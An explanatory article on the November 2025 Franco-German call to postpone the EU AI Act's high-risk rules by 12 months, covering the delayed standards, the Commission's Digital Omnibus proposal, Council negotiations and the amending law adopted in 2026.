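# The Franco-German call to delay the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, November 2025

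## The AI Act's high-risk rules and why their deadline was in doubt

On 18 November 2025, at the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty in Berlin, the German and French governments called on the European Union to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 months. Those rules are the core of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and most were due to apply less than nine months later. The next day, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a longer delay, and an amended version of its proposal became law in mid-2026.

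The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page illustrates with examples. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, or emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, only if the systems meet detailed requirements. Rules for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, mainly require telling people that they are dealing with a machine or machine-made material. Most AI systems fall into the lowest level, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

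An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. The products are those covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. The Commission's examples include AI in robot-assisted surgery.

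A provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) may conclude that a system whose use is listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption does not cover any system that profiles people.

Large language models appear in neither annex. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that models such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on such a model has the high-risk duties for the tool, while the model's developer has the general-purpose duties for the model. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act assigns that role to whoever gives a system its high-risk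 purpose. So Berlin and Paris wanted to postpone the rules on uses and products, not the chapter on models, which had applied since August 2025.

### What the rules require

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements that a high-risk system has to meet:

- Risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life.
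- Data governance: training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Technical documentation: the provider writes it before the system goes on sale, in enough detail for an authority to judge compliance.
- Record-keeping: the system logs events automatically.
- Transparency: the buyer gets instructions that explain what the system can do and where it fails.
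- Human oversight: people must be able to understand the output, overrule it and stop the system.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, at a level appropriate to the purpose.

A software company might sell a tool that scores each CV against the job description and passes the best fifty to a recruiter. The Commission lists CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk uses, and the tool can't be exempted from the high-risk rules because scoring people on their work history is profiling.

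Before the first sale, the company has to work out how its tool could harm applicants. The tool might mark down career gaps, and so penalize women who took parental leave. If the company trained the tool on ten years of a client's hiring decisions, it has to ask whether those decisions represent the people who apply now and whether they reflect past prejudice. It has to measure the tool's accuracy and state the result in the instructions, and design the screen so that a recruiter can question a low score and overrule it. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, changes and complaints. The company then assesses for itself whether the tool complies (the Act requires no outside inspector for hiring tools), signs a declaration that it does, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it has to keep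 monitoring the tool and report serious incidents.

If a supermarket chain buys the tool, it becomes the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, and has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put trained staff with real authority in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. Either side can be fined for breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

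### The original calendar

The Act gave companies and authorities time to prepare by starting in stages.

| Date in the original Act | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems |

The 2026 amendment moved the last two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market before the date that applies to it is generally exempt from the rules until its provider significantly changes the design. Cooley notes that further units of the same model may be sold under the same exemption. A later date therefore exempts more systems, some of them for years.

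### Standards, and why their absence matters

The Act deliberately sets no number for what counts as "sufficiently representative". Since 1985, EU legislators have limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The committee drafts a text, the national members collect comments in a public enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard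 with legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, a provider that follows such a standard has a "presumption of conformity" for the requirements the standard covers, and authorities must then prove that the system does not comply.

When asked about the late drafts in April 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers can develop high-risk systems without standards, though standards make compliance "much easier" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). Without standards, the maker of the CV tool would still know its duties, but it would have to invent its own tests for bias and accuracy, and might find out only from a regulator or a court whether they were good enough.

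The lack of standards has a more serious effect on providers of biometric systems. Under Article 43, they may assess their own systems if they have applied harmonised standards in full. If those standards do not exist and the Commission has issued no substitute specifications, they must use an outside certifier. Missing standards would therefore have sent more work to certification bodies that were also delayed.

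ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, could not simply replace the missing standards. It helps organisations set up an AI management system, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system in the Act.

### Three years of missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The AI Act was still a proposal then, so the committee began work before anyone knew the final wording of the requirements. The deadline was 30 April 2025.

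By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting "significant delays" to the Commission. In December Sven Stevenson, a senior official at the Dutch data protection authority, warned that time was starting to run out. In April 2025 the two organisations said publicly that the work would extend into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The first deadline passed at the end of that month.

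The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the old request with one that matched the final Act. The new request covered ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. The drafters had already said they would need until 2026, and they missed this deadline too.

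In September 2025, two months before the Berlin summit, JTC 21 gave national officials a more realistic forecast in a presentation circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The committee expected the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, while the Annex III rules would start on 2 August 2026. Governments therefore knew that companies would get the first standards at best a few weeks before they needed them, and quite possibly after. The committee said the standards were taking this long because nobody had written such standards before, consensus among participants from more than 20 countries takes time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting.

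The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures at a meeting on 14–16 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The aim was to have the key standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, which was still too late for the August deadline. The law firm CMS reported critics' objections that a smaller drafting group weakens consensus, and some of the drafters thought it would seriously harm the process.

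One standard has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management systems, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It changes less for the maker of the CV tool than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in declaring that it "changes everything". EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, the duty to have orderly procedures, and the summary in BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) mentions supply chains, changes to systems and the reporting of serious incidents. The harder technical questions, such as how to measure bias or judge a dataset, belong to other standards.

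Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal, listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, datasets, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as still under development in July 2026. On 21 October the European Parliament's researchers found that only EN 18286 was complete. In their emergency plan, CEN and CENELEC set themselves a target date of the end of December 2026.

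Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, also complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the standards. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, but the Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing them. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

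### Late authorities and late guidance

National governments had also fallen behind. By 2 August 2025, each member state was supposed to have named the authorities that would supervise companies under the Act. Some systems, including many Annex I products, also need a certificate from a conformity assessment body, an independent organisation that tests products and audits their makers. A national authority must approve each body before it can issue certificates under the Act, so a government that is late in naming the authority delays both that approval and the certificates manufacturers need.

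The European Commission reported delays at both of these points in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published the day after the summit. Parliament and the member states later agreed, blaming late standards and late national frameworks for a compliance burden "heavier than expected" in the second recital of the amending law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

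The Commission later missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 to give companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and put drafts out for consultation only on 19 May, according to the law firm Arendt.

### Calls for delay before the summit

Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, called for a moratorium on the AI Act in May 2025. He says that he was the first in Germany to do so publicly, and that people at best smiled at the idea. This account comes from his own ministry's press release, *Moratorium für den AI Act in greifbarer Nähe* (2026), issued a year later when a moratorium seemed within reach, so the claim to have been first deserves some caution. His reasons went beyond missing standards. He wanted no new AI rules until the EU had made the existing ones uniform and workable, and he wanted some industrial AI, in machinery and medical technology, excluded from the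 Act. He took the demand to the conference of German digital ministers and counts the federal digital minister among his allies there.

In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also called for a pause, complaining that the Act was due to take effect without common standards. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". Unlike the later Franco-German request, theirs also covered the rules for general-purpose models.

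The Commission's public position was unclear. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said in 2025 that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules began to apply. The newsletter adamleonsmith cited her remark alongside reports that the Commission was considering a delay. Yet when the companies' letter appeared, Regnier answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. On 16 September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, said that the high-risk stage should wait until its drawbacks were clearer. The same day, the Commission opened a call for evidence on simplifying the EU's digital laws, which drew 513 responses before it closed on 14 October, five weeks before the governments met in Berlin.

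## The call for a 12-month delay at the Berlin summit

On 29 August 2025, before Draghi made his remarks and the Commission opened its consultation, France and Germany agreed to take a common line on the AI Act. Their cabinets met in Toulon and adopted an economic agenda with 27 flagship projects, listed in the German Federal Government's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025). One project was the Berlin summit. In another, the two governments promised the Commission a joint proposal to simplify EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data, including a joint position on the "general application" of the AI Act. That phrase may already have referred to the timetable, since 2 August 2026 was the Act's general date of application, but the passage contains no date and no reference to high-risk systems.

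Earlier that week, Donald Trump had threatened tariffs and export restrictions against countries that regulate or tax digital services. Both leaders rejected the threat in Toulon, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. Their governments were promising looser rules, but Merz, the German chancellor, said that if Europeans improved their rules, they would do it in their own interest.

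Germany had publicly called for a delay before France did. *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*, an article from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes the French position in November as a shift towards earlier German demands to "stop the clock". Sweden and Czechia had been arguing for months for later dates. Spain and the Netherlands objected that a delay would weaken the Act's safeguards before they had a chance to work.

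Six days before the summit, Thomas Jarzombek, a junior minister at the German digital ministry (BMDS), told a parliamentary committee that Germany was pushing for a very extensive package to make the AI Act less bureaucratic. When a member of the far-right AfD asked whether the government had some sympathy for the American approach, Jarzombek replied that he took the American and Chinese plans very seriously but did not want AI to go entirely unregulated. He cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's warnings and said people had to be sure they could ride the dragon they were building.

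Jarzombek also said that his ministry had settled its positions with the labour ministry, so there would be no "German vote", the Brussels term for an abstention when the parties in Berlin's coalition cannot agree. A joint request with France would have been worth little if Germany had then abstained. The *Wortprotokollauszug der 11. Sitzung* (2025), which covers only the public part of the meeting, does not record Jarzombek mentioning 12 months. The committee discussed the next item, the Digital Omnibus, behind closed doors.

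By the time the summit opened, the French and German governments had both told the Commission what they wanted. Participants told the technology news site heise online that their wishes were largely coordinated (*European Digital Summit*). *Paris and Berlin want to work together*, published by Agence Europe just before the summit, put a request for postponement first among the points on which the two governments planned to present a united front.

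### What ministers and leaders said on 18 November

The day's first panel was about the Digital Omnibus, according to BMDS's *Programme* (2025). It brought together the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger; his French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff; the head of a European association of small digital firms; and Commissioner Virkkunen, whose proposal was due the next day. BMDS (2025) scheduled a press conference for the two ministers at 12:15 and one for Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, at 17:15.

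The French minister, Le Hénanff, made the request public first. At 12:25 Berlin time, Brandstätter (2025) reported in *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* that Le Hénanff had told the conference both governments supported a one-year delay. Merz was not due to speak for another three hours.

She justified the delay by saying that the Act came with too many uncertainties, which were slowing innovation in Europe, and that Europe could not risk holding back its own companies while the United States and China led the race (Armangau and Genovese (2025), in *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). Wildberger also supported a delay, but he questioned the way the Act works as well as its timing. He said that the world was moving so fast that the rules needed continual reworking, and that he did not want to rule out every risk in advance: "Let's first build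 the products." Companies should then, he said, take very seriously whether the products were safe and whether they had the right processes in place. Under the high-risk rules, a provider must instead examine and reduce the risks before the first sale.

Merz spoke at 15:45 and Macron followed at 16:00. Merz called for "a radical simplification of our regulatory practices", according to the AFP report *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (Space Daily, 2025). Macron said Europe had spent the past few years regulating its own companies and now had to "innovate before regulating".

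There is good evidence that Macron himself asked for 12 months, although his exact words come from a poor source. In *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay*, Collymore quotes him as saying "we ask for a 12-month postponement of compliance for high-risk AI systems", and adding that Europe should use the time to speed up its innovation agenda. The article appeared on a cryptocurrency news site and mistakenly lists "Brussels" among the countries in favour of a delay. But Le Hénanff had given the same figure that morning, and the German government put it in writing afterwards.

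That written statement from Berlin is the best evidence for Germany's position. AFP cited it in a later version of its report, which The Express Tribune published as *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'*. According to the statement, the two countries were calling for a 12-month delay to parts of the AI Act and for simpler data protection rules.

Merz's role is less clear. AFP does not quote him naming a number of months, and neither does *Germany news* (Hallam and Jones, 2025), which covered both speeches for the broadcaster DW. After the evening press conference, heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reported that both leaders welcomed a one-year delay, which is weaker than asking for one. The chancellery's own account, *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (German Federal Government, 2025), does not mention the AI Act and quotes Merz only as saying that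 unnecessary regulation must not hinder European innovation. It is fair to say that the German government made the request and that Merz publicly supported it.

In the same article, heise mistakenly wrote that the delay was for high-risk rules on large language models. The request did not apply to the separate chapter that covers those models.

### The joint paper

According to heise, the two governments also wrote a joint paper on changes to EU law, which would be the natural place to look for the exact wording of the request. BMDS's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), the official summit page, links to a joint press release from the day before, the text of Wildberger's opening speech and videos of the sessions, but not to the joint paper or a transcript of the leaders' press conference. Neither seems to be available online.

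Two other texts are easy to confuse with the joint paper. The *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* is a statement of principles that Austria put forward for all member states, according to Table.Media's *Digital summit* (2025). The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) dates from June 2026 and sets out criteria for judging how dependent a digital product or service is on foreign suppliers.

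Without the November paper, it is hard to tell from the published statements which rules the request covered. "Parts of the AI Act" could mean only the rules for Annex III systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. A 12-month delay would then have moved them to August 2027, when the rules for Annex I systems were due, so all the high-risk rules would have started together. Macron's reported words refer to high-risk systems in general and, taken literally, would also have moved the Annex I rules, to August 2028. The difference mattered to makers of medical devices and machinery, whose products come under the Annex I rules.

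### Less regulation for AI, more for the cloud

The delay was one item at a summit mainly about Europe's dependence on American technology. More than 1,000 guests were expected, and digital ministers or their representatives came from most of the EU. The evening before, the French and German digital industry associations had held a reception for over 700 people, according to *Europe does not want to be the technological "vassal"* (2025), an account by Numeum, the French association. Merz announced that companies had pledged to invest more than €12 billion in Europe's digital sector but, AFP noted, gave no further details. An EU initiative separately counted 18 new AI partnerships worth €1 billion, including one between the German software company SAP and Mistral.

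In *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, Blankertz (2025), an economist at the anti-monopoly group Rebalance Now, described an event with many pitches by company founders and no room for disagreement. She heard "first innovate, then regulate" at every opportunity. She also noted that the big American companies were absent from the stage, but that several belong to Bitkom, the German association that co-hosted the reception.

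France and Germany sought the delay but also wanted more regulation of cloud services. In their joint paper, according to heise, they accused some cloud and AI companies of "predatory practices" and called for the EU to apply the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest digital platforms, to cloud services. They also wanted the Commission to examine the AI market under the act. Virkkunen announced at the summit that the Commission was opening three investigations into cloud services. Two could bring Amazon's and Microsoft's services under the act, and the third concerned whether the cloud sector needed additional rules.

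This combination makes sense if the aim is to help European companies. The competition law applies to a few very large firms, most of them American, so tightening it has little effect on European start-ups. The high-risk rules apply to any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, wherever it is based. A delay therefore helps American makers of hiring tools as well as German ones, which made it a poorly targeted way to reduce dependence on the United States. Hallam and Jones noted that American technology companies, too, had complained about the EU's rules on AI and data.

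### Where Paris and Berlin differed

In August the two governments had agreed to work towards "targeted" preferences for European suppliers in strategic industries, including in public procurement. In Berlin Macron went further, arguing that Europeans should choose a European product wherever one exists. He pointed out that the Chinese shut foreigners out and that Americans strongly favour their own companies. Heise reported that he also saw this as partly a question of loyalty. The French economy minister, Roland Lescure, wanted European preference in both procurement and regulation, but without a general exclusion of American suppliers.

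Merz wanted the state to become an "anchor customer", a large and reliable buyer of European technology. He did not reject "Buy European" clauses but did not want to exclude anyone who follows the rules, and he sought sovereignty only where it is achievable. Fabian Mehring, the Bavarian minister who had called for a moratorium in May, defined sovereignty as the freedom to choose between good European products and strong international ones (Bavarian State Government's *Statement zum Europäischen Souveränitäts-Gipfel* (2025)). By that definition, a German authority that compares the offers and buys from Microsoft has lost no sovereignty. Macron would have objected to that purchase if a comparable European product was available.

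The ministers also had different priorities for regulation. Lescure stressed enforcement of the EU's existing laws on online platforms and digital markets, while Wildberger complained that regulation was too complicated. Jarzombek had told the Bundestag committee to expect differences like this, since France leans towards industrial policy and Germany towards the market.

They had no common position on a digital levy either. Germany's coalition agreement provides for a levy on large online platforms, but Merz said his government was still discussing what it would tax and how. He said the question of an American reaction would arise only after that. Postponing the high-risk rules was easier to agree on because it cost neither treasury anything and did not single out American companies.

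### What the call could change

On the Omnibus panel, Wildberger said he was curious what the next day would bring, though the most important date was already known. A leaked draft of the Commission's proposal, which Armangau and Genovese described on the day of the summit, moved the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. This 16-month delay was four months longer than the one France and Germany were asking for. The Commission attributed it to difficulties with the standards. Virkkunen also told the summit, before the leaders arrived, that a partial postponement was coming.

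Macron's speech therefore cannot have caused the Commission's proposal. Both heise and Blankertz described a one-year delay as part of the Commission's plan, but that was the length of the delay France and Germany had requested.

The two governments may have had more influence earlier, when they sent their wishes to Brussels. But companies, Draghi and other governments were also pressing for a delay in those months, and the standards were late regardless of the French and German position. The public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. If the Commission did act on the Franco-German request, it is odd that it chose a delay of a different length.

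France and Germany announced their support for a delay the day before the Commission published its proposal, which made it very unlikely that the delay would fail in the Council. The Commission can only propose changes to the AI Act, and Parliament and the Council must then agree to them. In the Council, four governments can block a proposal if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, so they could have stopped the delay by siding with Spain and the Netherlands.

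## The Commission's proposal and the law that came of it

On 19 November 2025, the day after the summit, the European Commission proposed in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) that the high-risk rules start only after it had formally declared that companies had adequate support to comply. That support could be harmonised standards, guidelines, or common specifications, which the Commission can issue itself when standards are missing. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the declaration and to Annex I systems twelve months after it.

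The Commission also set backstop dates, so that the wait could not go on indefinitely. If it made no declaration, or made one too late, the rules would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Some invented declaration dates show how the two parts fit together:

| Commission declares support ready | Annex III rules apply | Annex I rules apply |
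|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

If a declaration had come on 1 March 2027, the maker of the CV-scoring tool would have had until 1 September to comply. If it had come on 1 September 2027, the maker would have had six months, until March 2028, but the December 2027 backstop would have shortened that to three. Without any declaration, the maker would have had to comply in December 2027 even if the standards were still missing, the situation the delay was supposed to prevent.

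France and Germany had asked for a 12-month delay, which for Annex III systems meant August 2027. The Commission's proposal allowed a delay of up to 16 months for those systems and up to 12 months for Annex I systems. It could also have produced a shorter delay than the two governments wanted. If the Commission had made its declaration in January 2027, the Annex III rules would have applied in July, a month earlier than under the Franco-German request. Such an early declaration was unlikely given the state of the standards, but the proposal did not strictly require the standards to be finished.

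### Why fixed dates replaced the mechanism

Many governments wanted a delay but disliked this way of setting it. By February 2026 Cyprus, then chairing the Council's negotiations, had dropped the mechanism from its draft and turned the two backstop dates into fixed starting dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the written reactions of 21 governments. Sweden strongly supported the new dates, and Denmark wanted them agreed as quickly as possible. Estonia and Ireland also asked for fixed deadlines, for legal certainty.

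Germany, which gave the fullest explanation, agreed that standards were indispensable but thought the Commission's mechanism risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". A company would not have known its deadline until the Commission made its declaration, and might then have had only six months left. If the mechanism was kept, Germany said, the Commission should publish its criteria for judging whether support was adequate and give member states a stronger role in the decision, since national authorities would have to supervise most of the systems.

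Germany's preferred alternative was a fixed 12-month extension for both Annex III and Annex I systems. The statements in Berlin had not made clear whether the two governments also wanted to delay the product rules. Germany did by February 2026, and probably had in November too. In its comments, Germany also mentions a position paper dated 23 October 2025, almost four weeks before the summit.

France submitted no comment on the article that sets the dates. It may have been satisfied with the draft, or it may have given its views elsewhere.

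Austria wanted the rules to start on time and only the fines to start later. In the meantime, authorities could have advised companies and ordered corrections. This would have avoided the unfairness of fining companies before the standards were defined, while keeping the protection for the people affected. But companies would still have had to comply without those standards, and the other governments did not take up the idea.

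The final law used the fixed dates instead of the Commission's mechanism, which could never have delayed the rules beyond those dates. The mechanism could only have made the rules apply earlier, and for Annex III systems only if the Commission made its declaration before 2 June 2027. Legislators therefore gave up only the chance of an earlier start, in exchange for dates that companies could plan around. Neither version guaranteed that the standards would be ready in time. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) tells the Commission, in a recital (the part of a law that explains its purpose), to have the support in place "in due time".

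Denmark noticed that the February draft also seemed to postpone the Commission's overdue guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the final law excludes those guidelines from the delay. Denmark had also wanted the guidelines published at least six months before the rules start, but the law sets no such deadline.

### Industrial AI and the stalled talks

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Two parliamentary committees adopted a joint report on 18 March, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The full Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March. Parliament, the Council and the Commission could then begin the trilogue, their negotiations on a common text. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that they hoped to finish in late April but could not agree on Annex I, the list of product laws.

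Germany wanted to move industrial AI out of the Act, so that manufacturers would deal with AI under the product laws they already followed. Bavaria's digital minister had made a similar demand for machinery and medical technology in May 2025. In its February comments, Germany also asked that the output of generative AI used exclusively in industry not have to be marked as machine-made until August 2027.

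The French position on industrial AI is less clear. In February France asked for a narrower change that would spare bodies that already certify medical devices some of the paperwork for certifying AI. It wanted to delete two codes from the list that defines what each body may assess, but the final list still contains codes for medical devices. On 17 July the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) declared industrial AI "a key priority" and called for more ambition in the remaining simplification packages, including the digital one. Both institutions had already approved the AI law by then, so the declaration is weak evidence of what France wanted during the talks.

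The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, although the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the press release about it to 6 May. Germany got part of what it wanted, since the deal removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, but not other products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The deal moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Manufacturers of Section A products have to follow both the AI Act and the law covering their product. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the product laws. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules for Annex I systems take effect.

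The maker of an industrial robot with an AI safety system must therefore still meet requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy, but will find them in one law instead of two. The new requirements must also reflect the AI Act's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. How much protection the change removes depends on what the Commission writes. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, so delays in writing those standards affect them too.

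Makers of the products left in Section A got three forms of relief:

- The Commission must identify, by 2 August 2027, where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and may then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* describes this as the compromise on industrial AI. It speaks of implementing acts, but the law requires delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months.
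- The law narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally fall outside the definition, while software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would fall within it.
- Certification bodies already approved under a product law may assess AI in those products if they meet certain conditions, and have 18 months to apply for approval under the AI Act. This should ease the shortage of certifiers.

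### How the other proposals fared

The Commission had also proposed to relax several duties unrelated to the timetable. Parliament and the Council accepted most of these changes but restored some of the safeguards.

Since February 2025, the Act had required every provider and deployer to ensure that its staff know enough about AI, which the Act calls AI literacy. The Commission wanted to drop this duty. Instead, it and governments would "encourage" companies to train people. Estonia objected that these skills matter for competitiveness and that governments should help companies with the duty rather than take it over. The final law is close to Estonia's view. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign trained people to oversee them.

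The original Act already let companies decide whether their own systems were high-risk, through an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. A provider that claimed the exemption had to write down its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to abolish the registration and keep the written assessment, which authorities could ask to see. Euronews's account could leave the mistaken impression that the Commission wanted to introduce self-assessment as something new.

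A company that sells a tool that only puts CVs into a uniform format might decide that the tool is exempt. Under the proposal, a rejected applicant or a journalist would have found no public record of that decision, and an authority would have needed some other reason to ask about it. The final law keeps the registration, but the provider no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. Italy had opposed both cuts, arguing that authorities need the summary to decide which claims to investigate first. Sweden had wanted to abolish the registration.

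The Commission also sought more power for its AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose models. The office would become the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also develops the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office would supervise an assistant that OpenAI sells and runs on its own model, while a national authority would still supervise a hiring tool that a start-up builds on OpenAI's model.

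Parliament and the Council agreed, and extended the office's role to cases where the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. But they left several areas to national authorities, including critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police and border authorities. They also wrote the office's powers into the law. The Commission had wanted to define them later in its own act, but the Netherlands objected that the power to impose penalties belonged in the law itself. The office can now inspect business premises, make a company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies.

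Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, get some advantages that smaller firms already had. They can use a simpler form for technical documentation, and their quality management only has to be proportionate to their size. For most breaches, their maximum fine is now the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. The Commission had proposed the same rule for fines on banned practices, but the final law doesn't include it.

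The last of these changes concerns sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health. A company may need such data to check whether its system discriminates, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing it. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, and the Commission wanted to extend it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. Under the new law, the supermarket chain that bought the CV tool could check for itself whether the tool gives lower scores to applicants of a particular ethnic origin.

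The proposal would have allowed companies to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where "necessary and proportionate". The final law allows it only where "strictly necessary", and only if the suspected bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The company must also show that other data, including artificial data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

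### A new ban and an earlier date for marking

The law's most important addition to the Commission's proposal is a ban on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Spain had proposed a new ban in the Council, with support from Ireland and Slovenia. Finland opposed adding prohibitions because they could delay the whole law, and Belgium supported the aim on condition that it did not cause a delay.

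The ban covers "nudification" apps, which are made to undress people in photographs. It can also apply to a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The law suggests measures such as filters and training the model to refuse. A business that uses an image generator breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the forbidden material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

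The same date applies to the marking of AI-generated content. The Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a way that machines can detect, and systems already on the market had to comply by 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed giving those systems six more months, until February 2027. Poland called the extension a "key red line", arguing that platforms, fact-checkers and regulators need the marks to detect manipulated content. Belgium, Greece, Austria and Spain also opposed it. Poland was willing to consider three months as a compromise, and the final law gives providers four.

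### Adoption, and what stayed the same

Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. A research page from Parliament gives the Council's date as 29 May, probably by mistake. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, six days before 2 August, when the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would otherwise have started to apply.

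The calendar now looks like this:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, unchanged, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; marking duty for older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI |
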